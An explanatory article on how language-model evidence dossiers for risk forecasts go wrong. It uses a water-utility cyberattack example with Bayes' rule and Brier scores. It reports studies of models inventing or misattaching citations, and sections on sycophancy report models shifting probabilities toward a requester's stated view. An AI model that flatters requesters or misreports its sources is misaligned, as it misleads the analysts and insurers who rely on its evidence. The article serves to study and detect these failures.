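# Errors in evidence dossiers compiled by language models for risk forecasts, and how to catch them

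## How a model-compiled dossier becomes a probability

Judgmental forecasting means estimating how probable an event is by weighing evidence, without relying on a statistical model alone. Intelligence analysts, insurers and policy researchers use it when there is too little data for a formula, such as when they estimate whether a government will fall this year or a cyberattack will cut off a city's water. A forecaster usually starts from a base rate, which is how often the event has happened in comparable past cases, and then adjusts for what is different about the present case. The comparable cases are called the reference class, and choosing them takes judgment. For the water question, the reference class could be attacks on American water utilities or attacks on utilities of every kind, and the two can yield very different base rates.

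Gathering evidence is slow, so people who estimate risks now often give the work to a language model. The model returns an evidence dossier, which is the set of cited claims, figures and status reports it gathers before anyone sets a probability. Many dossiers come from deep research agents, language-model systems that search the web over many steps and write a cited report. Such a dossier can contain faulty citations, lean toward what the requester (the person who asked for it) already believes, treat a proposed law as one in force, or give a base rate with no data behind it. How much harm each error does depends on what happens between the request and the final probability.

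### From the request to the number

An analyst at an insurance company might want the probability that a cyberattack will interrupt the drinking water of at least 100,000 Americans before the end of 2027. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a request as a query plus an information set. The query specifies the target, the date and the rule for deciding what happened, and the information set contains whatever is available before the forecast. The model takes an action, such as running a search or a calculation, uses the result to update its working state, and repeats this process until it gives an answer.

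The analyst first words the question, and a phrase such as "I assume this is very unlikely" can bias the whole dossier toward a low answer. The model then turns the question into search queries, which can be one-sided. Queries about attacks return reports of attacks and miss the utilities that had none, because those utilities make no news. Next the model opens some of the pages, and it may misjudge how old their contents are, because the date on a page is unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a search limited to January–September 2024 that returned a page dated 14 January mentioning a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October.

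The model then summarizes each page in a few sentences and may drop a word such as "proposed", so that a bill is reported as a law. It attaches a citation to each claim, but the cited page may contain something else or may not exist. It proposes a base rate, perhaps 2% a year, and can state that figure just as fluently without having counted anything. It often adds its own probability, which may not follow from the evidence in the dossier. Xu and colleagues point out that an agent's reasoning can read coherently and still end in a conclusion that the earlier steps do not support. Finally, the analyst reviews the dossier and sets the number, but may leave all the earlier mistakes in place because of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking).

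For example, Metaculus, a forecasting platform that holds tournaments for bots and people, publishes the prompt its own bots use. The bot searches the web, and a model then receives the question, some background, the rules for settling it and many paragraphs of news summary under the words "Your research assistant says". The model has to name the outcome that would follow if nothing changed, describe one path to Yes and one to No, and end with a percentage. The bot collects five forecasts from this prompt and submits an aggregate, which evens out chance variation in how the model weighs the summary but doesn't correct mistakes in the summary, because all five forecasts are based on it.

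### Weighing the evidence: Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic for getting from a base rate to a final probability, and it is simplest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so 10% is 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable that evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

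where the prior odds are the odds before the evidence and the posterior odds are the odds after it. With several pieces of evidence, the forecaster multiplies by each ratio in turn.

Suppose the analyst accepts a 10% base rate for a major attack over the whole period. The dossier reports that a security agency has found intruders inside the control systems of several utilities, and the analyst judges such a finding to be four times as probable if a major attack is coming as it is if none is coming. The odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. If the agency never reported this, the analyst should have given the item a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability should have stayed at 10%.

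Ratios can be multiplied this way only when each item adds information that the others don't. If the dossier also cites a newspaper article that only repeats the agency's statement, an analyst who counts the article as a second item with a ratio of 4 gets odds of 16:9, or 64%, even though both items come from the same statement.

Few forecasters write out the multiplication of prior odds by likelihood ratios, but keeping it in mind helps them locate errors. A bad base rate distorts the prior odds, and that distortion carries through every later step. A false citation or a misread bill produces a wrong likelihood ratio.

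### Scoring the forecast: the Brier score

The Brier score measures forecast error once the deadline has passed. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. The analyst's 31% scores (0.31 − 1)² = 0.48 if the attack comes and 0.31² = 0.10 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating the probability they believe.

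The score depends heavily on the mix of questions. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, and a forecaster who knew only that and answered 33% every time would have scored 0.22. For events that each happen one time in a hundred, answering 1% every time scores about 0.01 with no skill.

### How good model forecasters are now

FutureEval, the Metaculus tournament series, gets around that difficulty by having bots and people forecast the same questions. Its head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bot team gave to what happened and h is the probability the human team gave to it. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the people did better. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of the ten best of 173 bots with a team of ten professional forecasters chosen for their track records. Over 99 shared questions,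 the bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the sample does not show which team was more accurate.

The gap between bots and professionals was even smaller in the summer round. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a bot score of −0.26, again far from statistical significance (p = 0.935), compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability, in relative terms, than the professionals did, while −0.26 means about a quarter of one percent less. Individual professionals still have an edge, but it is shrinking. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer.

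Results from ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, lists several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the Institute relies on a statistical extrapolation to make the comparison, and it admits that this grows less reliable over time. The benchmark's leading system, from the company Cassi AI, compiles something very like a dossier. It generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material, and filters it for relevance and recency before asking an ensemble of models for forecasts. On questions of this type, evidence gathered by a model can support forecasts that are, on average, at or near the best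 human level.

### Why a good average does not vouch for one dossier

An average over many dossiers can be close to zero even if some individual forecasts were badly wrong, and the requester has only one dossier. Metaculus found that the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions in the spring tournament, but the totals were nearly level because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The confidence interval's half-width of 3.6 points over 99 questions implies a standard deviation of roughly 18 points per question, so the two teams often gave noticeably different probabilities to what happened.

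Risk forecasts can also take much longer to check. The spring questions resolved between January and May 2026; a typical one asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A bot's maker learns within months which forecasts failed and can check what the research missed. An analyst who puts a 1% annual probability on a city losing its water may wait decades for a correction. If twenty such questions resolve and the event never happens, that result had an 82% chance if the true probability is 1% per question and a 36% chance if it is 5%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.3, which is weak evidence for 1% over 5%.

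A large relative error in a small probability also has little effect on the Brier score. When an event has true probability p, a forecast of f has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². With p at 1%, the expected score is 0.0099 for the correct forecast and 0.0115 for a forecast of 5%. The fivefold error worsens the score by 0.0016, the same amount as forecasting 54% when the true probability is 50%, though the first error matters far more to an insurer setting a premium.

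Paleka and colleagues argue that forecasting platforms favour topics that competitive forecasters find interesting, and a benchmark built from past questions can use only those that resolve inside its window. They see little evidence that success on such sets carries over to forecasting in general. *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the ForecastBench result, says the benchmark's questions differ from the emerging risks and sparse-data problems that decision-makers bring to the company. It adds that GPT-4.5's forecasts on the benchmark correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices the model was given. A model forecasting a rare disaster would usually have no market price to copy.

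Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's results provide a partial answer. Many of its market questions call for judgment about novel, one-off events, and Cassi's system now ranks above the superforecaster median on the market questions. But a novel event that a market will settle is still quite different from a rare event that may not happen for thirty years. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but treats as unsettled how fast that skill declines as questions become less conventional. The pace of AI progress is one subject on which forecasters already have a poor record. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one.

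### Published estimates that already use model output

The best documented case comes from cybersecurity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, it estimates yearly economic damage from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. People compiled the baseline for a world without useful AI from historical rates in media, government and industry sources, and an expert reviewed each model.

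That left thousands of estimates to make of how much an AI of a given ability would raise each factor. Human experts would have needed weeks or months for a single scenario, so the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security experts. Every prompt included the factor's baseline figures, so a mistake in a baseline would reach all five simulated experts, and their agreement would not be evidence that the figure was right.

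For one ransomware scenario, the team also had estimates from nine human experts. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the factors are multiplied together. If two quantities are each 70% lower than the experts' estimates, the total is 9% of the experts' figure. In places, the two sets of estimates for the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten. The model was also sometimes inconsistent, predicting a smaller effect from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt specified that this AI could solve all the easier ones.

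We don't know which side was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues think the model may understate total risk, but the human figures are not a reliable standard for judging it. In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts disagreed widely when they turned benchmark results into probabilities of a successful attack. One expert checked all the model's values for the nine scenarios for implausible ones. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

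Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, makes lighter use of model output in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It publishes probabilities and written reasoning from three AI forecasting companies (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch) alongside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community, so readers can compare them. The model output does not feed into the human estimates. The expert forecasts cover six of the events.

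## Citations that do not exist or do not support the claim

The analyst in the water example moved from 10% to 31% because the dossier reported intruders in the control systems of several utilities. Whether that step was justified depends on the citation behind the report. A citation can fail in four ways, and a dossier on the water question might contain all of them:

- The source does not exist. The dossier cites a federal agency's 2025 report on attacks against utilities, with a plausible title and report number, but the agency never published one.
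- The source exists but is about something else. The link beside the claim about intruders opens a notice on lead pipes.
- The source is on the topic but does not state the claim. The link opens a genuine advisory on water-system security, which warns that intruders could reach the controls. It does not report that any have.
- The citation is missing or incomplete. One sentence gives both the number of utilities attacked and the population they serve, but cites only the advisory. The population figure came from a news article that the dossier never mentions.

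A citation supports a claim if the cited page states what the sentence attributes to it. An analyst can catch an invented source by looking it up, but has to read the page to check whether it supports the claim.

### Invented sources

Language models invent sources most often when they write from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. They then looked for each title in four bibliographic indexes. Of 24,518 responses, 55% gave a title that matched no paper. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10%, but it declined to answer about half the time and invented 21% of the references it supplied. The passages were probably harder than average,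 because 50 of the 69 had been published with a fabricated reference.

Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, it often got other details wrong. The journal was correct in 97% of these references, but the author list was correct in only 52%. Typically the model got the first author right and made up the others. Some responses paired a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper. For example, the identifier given for a cardiovascular study led to an article on orthodontics. When a citation in a dossier leads to an unrelated source, the model may therefore have named the right paper but given the wrong identifier.

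Search makes models' citations much more reliable. *MagTrace* (2026), a test on the magnetic order of materials, scores whether cited papers exist, are eligible and support the claim. The score rose from 0.425 without search to 0.812 with a single search and 0.867 with a full agent. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) finds that only 1–2% of the web addresses cited in real conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek were invented. Software can detect and sometimes repair dead or invented links. Analysts should expect few invented sources from a deep research agent, but many from a model with search switched off.

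### Real papers attached to the wrong claims

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) measured the citation errors that remain when the sources are real. Its benchmark consists of 12,553 unsolved biomedical research questions with no answer key, so a model cannot do well by reproducing an expected source. Three open-weight models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) worked on the questions with ten biomedical search tools, and Jeong audited the 4,863 citations they produced.

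The first check looked up each identifier, and about 35 (0.7%) did not lead to a record. An earlier pass had overcounted invented citations more than tenfold because it treated temporary database failures as missing records. A single failed lookup is therefore weak evidence that a model invented a citation.

For the second check, Jeong had an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, read the title and abstract of each real source and decide whether they supported the claim. The judge rated 37.4% of the 4,649 real citations as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it at all. The last group includes both unrelated papers and papers on the right topic that don't make the claim.

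In one case a model wrote that vaccine efficacy "remained ~91%" against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited a real ophthalmology article that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly correct, and the model named the right trial in its text. A reader who checked only that the link opened would have missed the error, while one who read the article might have wrongly concluded that the model had made up the number.

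The 15.9% estimate depends on the judge. A judge from a different model family put the rate at 10.6%. Checking only abstracts does not seem to explain the failures, since a re-check of 149 citations against the full text gave 16.1%. The rate also varied with the model that supplied the citations, from 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4, which supplied most of them, to 56.7% for GLM-5.1, which supplied only 97.

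Jeong, who is not a clinician, also checked 50 citations by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, and found 6 unsupported, while the two judges had found 18 and 11. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so these counts don't show how common unsupported citations are overall. The judges may have been too strict, or Jeong, as a lay reader, may have accepted papers too readily when they were on the right topic. An analyst checking a dossier outside their own field could make the same mistake.

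Bad citations were about as common in answers that met the benchmark's requirement to cite real evidence as in answers that did not (risk ratio 1.07, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31), so the overall quality of an answer did not help to locate them. Jeong also audited reference answers that a language model had written for the questions. Nearly all the identifiers in those answers were real, but about 74% led to a paper that did not support the claim.

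### Three tests on every citation

Most risk dossiers cite web pages, and Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested citations of that kind. They ran 14 models as deep research agents on 130 queries from two existing benchmarks. A program split each report into sentences, matched the sentences to their links and fetched every linked page. Each pairing of a sentence with a link then went through three pass-or-fail tests:

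- Link Works: the address returns readable content.
- Relevant Content: an LLM judge finds that the page is on the same topic as the sentence.
- Fact Check: an LLM judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The citation fails if the page contradicts them or omits them, or if the judge is uncertain.

The table gives the percentage of citations that passed each test.

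| Model | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
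| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

Every frontier model scored above 94% for working links and above 80% for relevance, but only 39% to 77% of their citations passed the fact check. The three open-weight models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of the queries. Newer models have replaced most of those in the table, so the exact rates are out of date, but newer versions do not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Claude Opus 4.5 on the fact check, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

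A sentence that fails the fact check may still be true, because citing the wrong page is enough to fail. The program also checks each link against all the uncited sentences that precede it in a passage. If an agent writes three sentences and puts one link after the last, the page has to support all three, so some of the failures are really missing citations. An automated judge gives the verdicts. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50–100 verdicts by hand, but they do not report how often they agreed with it.

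Onweller and colleagues also cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, for the relevance test, so a long document that reaches the topic late could fail. It is unclear whether they did the same for the fact check, because they mention the cut only for relevance, but their pseudocode passes the same fetched text to both tests. If they did, a figure deep inside a government report would count as absent, and the true rates of support would be higher than those in the table.

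Failure rates are much lower when researchers count only contradictions. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked models about single facts that had recently changed, such as a footballer's club. Using OpenAI's search tool, GPT-5.6 Luna gave a citation that contradicted its own answer in 2.6% of cases. Short factual answers are also easier to source than long reports. In *MagTrace*, when models could search, abstracts that failed to support a claim more often left it out than contradicted it. The usual faulty citation is therefore harder to notice than a factual error, because nothing on the cited page conflicts with the dossier.

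Missing citations are also common. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that only 30–46% of claims were supported by a citation placed directly after them. Other links in the same response supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims were supported only by pages the chatbot had retrieved but not cited. About 15–20% had no support in anything it had retrieved, and these claims scored lowest for factual accuracy.

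### More searching, less support

A longer search can make a dossier's citations less reliable. Onweller and colleagues limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls (single actions such as a search). The share of GPT-5.4's citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% at 2 calls to 46% at 10, 38% at 50 and 17% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80% to 74%, 61% and 58% at the same limits. Both models' link and relevance scores stayed above 92%, so neither score would have revealed the decline.

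Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, arguing that a model attaches facts to the wrong page more often when it has to combine more pages. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. A report written after two calls probably makes fewer and simpler claims, which are easier to support. The scores for reports written after few calls may also come from small samples. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage, and the starting scores of 78.6% and 80.0% could be 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 5, so the size of the decline is less certain than its direction.

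The share of claims supported by their citations also depends on how much of each source the model reads. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) kept one small model fixed and varied the number of characters it read from each source. Increasing this from 400 to 1,500 raised the share of supported claims from 0.45 to 0.58 when the model used papers it had retrieved, and from 0.37 to 0.58 when it was given papers that human authors had cited on the same subject. Having the right papers was therefore little help when the model read only their opening lines. Larger models can read far more text, so the exact figures do not apply to them.

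However, larger models sometimes answer without opening a page. Search engines show a short extract, or snippet, with each result, and in its normal setting GPT-5.6 Luna answered from snippets alone 54% of the time. When Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations the same search results, the cited page contradicted the answer in 6.4% of cases where the model had opened nothing, against 2.3% where it cited a page it had opened. Enrique Lores became chief executive of PayPal on 1 March 2026. When they asked Luna that August whether Alex Chriss held the post, it ran one search, opened no page, answered yes and cited an old article on PayPal's own site.

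Outdated answers and bad citations tended to occur together. When Walters and colleagues asked open questions and requested a source, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers but only 6 of 694 current ones. Anyone who opened the link would have found the conflict in most of the outdated cases.

### How errors arise as text passes between agents

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher retrieves and condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Comparing the report with the web pages reveals that a sentence is unsupported, but not which agent was responsible. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each agent's output with its input in three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

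They sort the mistakes into four types. A hallucination is a sentence that the agent's inputs do not fully support. In "uncited input reliance", the inputs support the sentence, but a necessary part of them had no citation. In "uncited output", the inputs had citations, but the agent dropped them all. In "insufficient citations", the agent kept some citations, but not enough to cover the sentence.

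An LLM judge finds the type by elimination:

1. It looks for passages in the agent's inputs that support the sentence. If they do not fully support it, the mistake is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the mistake is uncited input reliance.
3. It looks at the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the mistake is uncited output.
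4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence. If these no longer support it, the mistake is insufficient citations. Otherwise the sentence passes.

For example, the sentence about the attacked utilities and the population they serve passes the first three steps because the orchestrator's notes contain both facts, each with its own citation. But the sentence cites only the advisory. In the fourth step, the judge removes the passage from the news article, finds nothing left to support the population figure, and labels the sentence "insufficient citations". On 50 sentences that people also labelled, the method gave the same label 76% of the time.

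Hirsch and colleagues applied the test to 20 queries and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each query. The table gives the percentage of sampled outputs with a mistake.

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from one page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Searcher, summary of one page | – | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Searcher, summary of several pages | 62.0 | – | – |
| Planner | 22.0 | – | – |
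| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter (drafts chapters) | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Agents that handled one page at a time made few mistakes, and most of the others made many. Part of the difference may come from the models rather than the task. AI-Q ran its researcher on a small open-weight model and its orchestrator on GPT-5.2, while TrajectoryKit used one small model everywhere and hallucinated at every stage. Hirsch and colleagues did not run a system with the same model in different roles, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

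They also traced faulty sentences in the final reports to their origin. They started with the orchestrator. If its sentence was faithful to its inputs and correctly cited, they moved to the agent that wrote those inputs, and so on until they found a mistake or reached a web page. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began at the orchestrator and 14.8% at the researcher agent.

That is surprising, since the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. One reason is that many of its notes never reached the report. The method also stops at the first mistake it finds, so if the researcher misreported a fact and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% therefore does not mean that the notes were sound.

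About 31% of the final-report errors in AI-Q were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, 95% were hallucinations, and the orchestrator repeatedly attached made-up precise statistics to real sources. Such errors are especially harmful to forecasters, because they use precise figures to calculate base rates.

Later stages can also pass on an early mistake without adding any of their own. In one AI-Q run, the search tool's summary included a claim, found in none of the retrieved pages, that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into joint databases. The researcher repeated the claim and attached the links that came with the summary. The orchestrator then reported "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA [space situational awareness] databases" and cited real news articles. In another run, the researcher invented a feature of a cloud-computing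 service, including the commands for using it. The orchestrator then described the feature more vaguely, which made the invention harder to spot.

### Two changes that improved citations

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 queries. One replaced the researcher's notes with raw extracts from the pages the notes cited, so the orchestrator worked from the most reliable material in the system. The other added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use uncited information.

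Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation whose cited sources support them. It rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and to 69.6% with the instruction. Citation precision, which measures how many citations are relevant to their sentences, rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. Scores for the overall quality of the reports barely changed. The recall gains of about five percentage points are modest next to standard errors of three to four points, so the evidence that either change works is encouraging but not firm.

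The instruction also changed which mistakes remained. Sentences that the orchestrator had left without any citation fell from 48% of errors to 13%. All the orchestrator's citation mistakes together fell only from 70% of errors to 60%, so other kinds of citation mistake made up a larger share. Telling a model to cite everything may partly replace sentences that visibly lack a source with sentences whose source does not support them.

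### Why a working link is weak evidence

In results from Onweller and colleagues, 98.7% of Claude Opus 4.5's links worked and 76.8% of its citations passed the fact check. A citation can pass only if its page loads, so 77.8% of the citations with working links passed (76.8/98.7). Finding that a link opens, without reading the page, therefore raises the probability that the citation supports the claim from 76.8% to 77.8%.

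For Claude Opus 4.5, 98.7% of links worked and 76.8% of citations were supported. A supported citation always has a working link, and an unsupported one has a working link with probability (98.7 − 76.8)/(100 − 76.8), or 94%. The likelihood ratio for a working link is therefore 1.06. Every GPT-5.4 link worked, so its ratio is exactly 1 and the analyst learns nothing from a working link. Confirming that the page is on the right topic adds little more, raising the probability of support to at most 80% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 51% for GPT-5.4.

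The most important fault for a forecaster is therefore a citation to a page that is on topic but does not state the claim. Invented sources are rare when the model searches, and a lookup exposes most of them. An unrelated page is obvious to anyone who opens it, and a sentence with no citation at least looks unsourced. None of these checks catches an on-topic page, and the detail missing from it is often the one that determines the likelihood ratio. In the water example, the advisory warns that intruders could reach the controls, but the dossier cites it as evidence that they did. Such a general warning may justify a ratio of only 1, which would leave the estimate at 10%.

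These errors accumulate across a dossier. If the argument depends on five items and each has a 77% chance of being supported by its citation, the chance that all five are supported is 27%, assuming the failures are independent. If each has a 48% chance, the chance for all five is under 3%.

Readers who find an unsupported citation should treat the claim as unsourced and look for it elsewhere, rather than assume it is false. Jeong's vaccine figure was roughly correct even though its citation was faulty. A cited page can also support a claim without being a good reason to believe it. eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* describes a consulting report that relied on a teenage blogger's post for a claim about automation at JPMorgan. PwC Middle East said it was correcting the citations in the affected reports. A dossier can still be one-sided even if all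 its citations are sound.

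## How the requester's expectations shape the search and the conclusion

An analyst who begins the water request with "I assume this is very unlikely" tells the model what answer they expect. That expectation can affect which searches the model runs, which pages it relies on and what it concludes from them. A model is sycophantic if it shifts toward the requester's view by more than that view justifies as evidence. Some opinions are strong evidence, though, so a shift toward the requester's view is not always a mistake.

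### When a model should follow the requester

Suppose the analyst used to run a water utility's control systems, and people with this background call an attack "very unlikely" twice as often when none is coming as when one is. The analyst's opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, which lowers a 10% estimate (odds of 1:9) to odds of 1:18, or about 5%. A model that lowers its estimate to 5% has updated correctly, and if it goes down to 2%, only the drop from 5% to 2% is sycophancy.

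Whether the requester turns out to be right does not settle whether the model was sycophantic in shifting toward their view. Some researchers call a shift toward a user's correct belief "progressive" sycophancy and a shift toward a false one "regressive". *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) uses these terms only as labels, because following a correct belief may be ordinary updating. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge an update by the support available at the time. That standard suits forecasting because nobody knows the outcome when the model writes the dossier.

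Even a justified update on the analyst's opinion can mislead the analyst. The 5% estimate already includes that opinion, so an analyst who treats the estimate as independent support and lowers their own further counts the opinion twice. Adding the newspaper article that repeats the security agency's statement would double-count that statement in the same way. A dossier is most useful when it contains information requesters did not already have, so ideally their opinion would not affect it at all.

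### Comparing the user's opinion with a stranger's

To measure sycophancy, researchers have to work out how much of a shift the opinion justified. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, approach this by asking a model for the same probability under three conditions:

- Abstract: the prompt gives some evidence and no opinion.
- Third-party belief: the prompt adds that a named stranger believes the outcome will occur.
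- User belief: the prompt replaces the stranger's name with "I".

Atwell and colleagues' descriptive measure is the change in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), between conditions. The change from no opinion to a stranger's opinion shows how much weight the model gives to anyone's view. The further change from a stranger's opinion to the user's shows how much extra weight the model gives a view because it is the user's, and they treat this extra weight as sycophancy.

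Their normative measure tests whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other. The model also states its probability for the outcome before the evidence, P(X), and how probable the evidence would be with and without the outcome, P(E|X) and P(E|not X). Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should have reached:

P\*(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|not X)(1 − P(X))]

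If a model's estimates of these three quantities are 10%, 40% and 10%, its answer should be 31%. An answer of 45% is off by 14 points, and if the answer rises to 55% once the user has expressed a belief, that belief has added another 10 points of error. Researchers can calculate these errors without knowing the correct answer, so they can use the method on questions that have not resolved.

The table gives the descriptive results when each model stated its probability directly. Positive numbers are shifts toward the opinion. The two steps do not always add up exactly to the total.

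| Model | Stranger's opinion | Extra for the user's opinion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.152 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.294 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.398 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.551 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 |

Every model gave the user's opinion more weight than a stranger's, and each difference was statistically significant, though the sizes varied widely. If the shifts are reported in natural logarithms, the total shift would take a 10% estimate to 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 26% for the smallest Llama model. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also appeared when the opinion was a stranger's, so a test without that comparison would have greatly overstated its sycophancy.

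The normative results are harder to interpret. With no opinion in the prompt, a model's stated probability typically differed by about 0.2 to 0.45 from the one its other answers implied. Adding the user's opinion changed this error by −0.03 to +0.06. The error rose when the model had already moved too far in response to the evidence and fell when it had not moved far enough, partly because raising a probability that is already too high always makes it worse. The small overall change shouldn't reassure a forecaster much, because a pull toward the requester's view doesn't average out over many questions the way random inconsistency tends to.

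The comparison with a stranger works only if the two opinions deserve equal weight. That assumption is reasonable here, since neither person has any stated expertise, but it would not hold for the former utility engineer. Most of the models are also small or old.

### Pleasing the user or trusting the prompt

Shapira and colleagues tested newer models, two from OpenAI (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5). They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer, which they attributed to the user, a stranger, an expert, a reference work or a search tool.

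The models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from the user than from a stranger, which agrees with BASIL. But they adopted it far more often when the source looked credible. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. The higher a source's stated past accuracy, the more often the models followed it.

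Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the models were trying to please the user. They told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases, so the shift does not seem to depend on the user seeing the answer.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure sycophancy in ordinary prose, which is closer to what a dossier contains. They took 349 propositions and had models write 32 prompts about each, ranging from sceptical to credulous. They discarded prompts that contained new evidence. LLM judges then estimated the probability of the proposition implied by each prompt (v) and by the tested model's response (c). For each proposition, Botas and colleagues fitted a line:

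logit(c) = α + β × logit(v)

Here logit means log-odds, α reflects how plausible the model rates the proposition in general, and β is how far the response moves per unit change in the user's stance. The Pander Score is the average β times 100. At a score of 20, the response moves on average a fifth as far as the user's stance.

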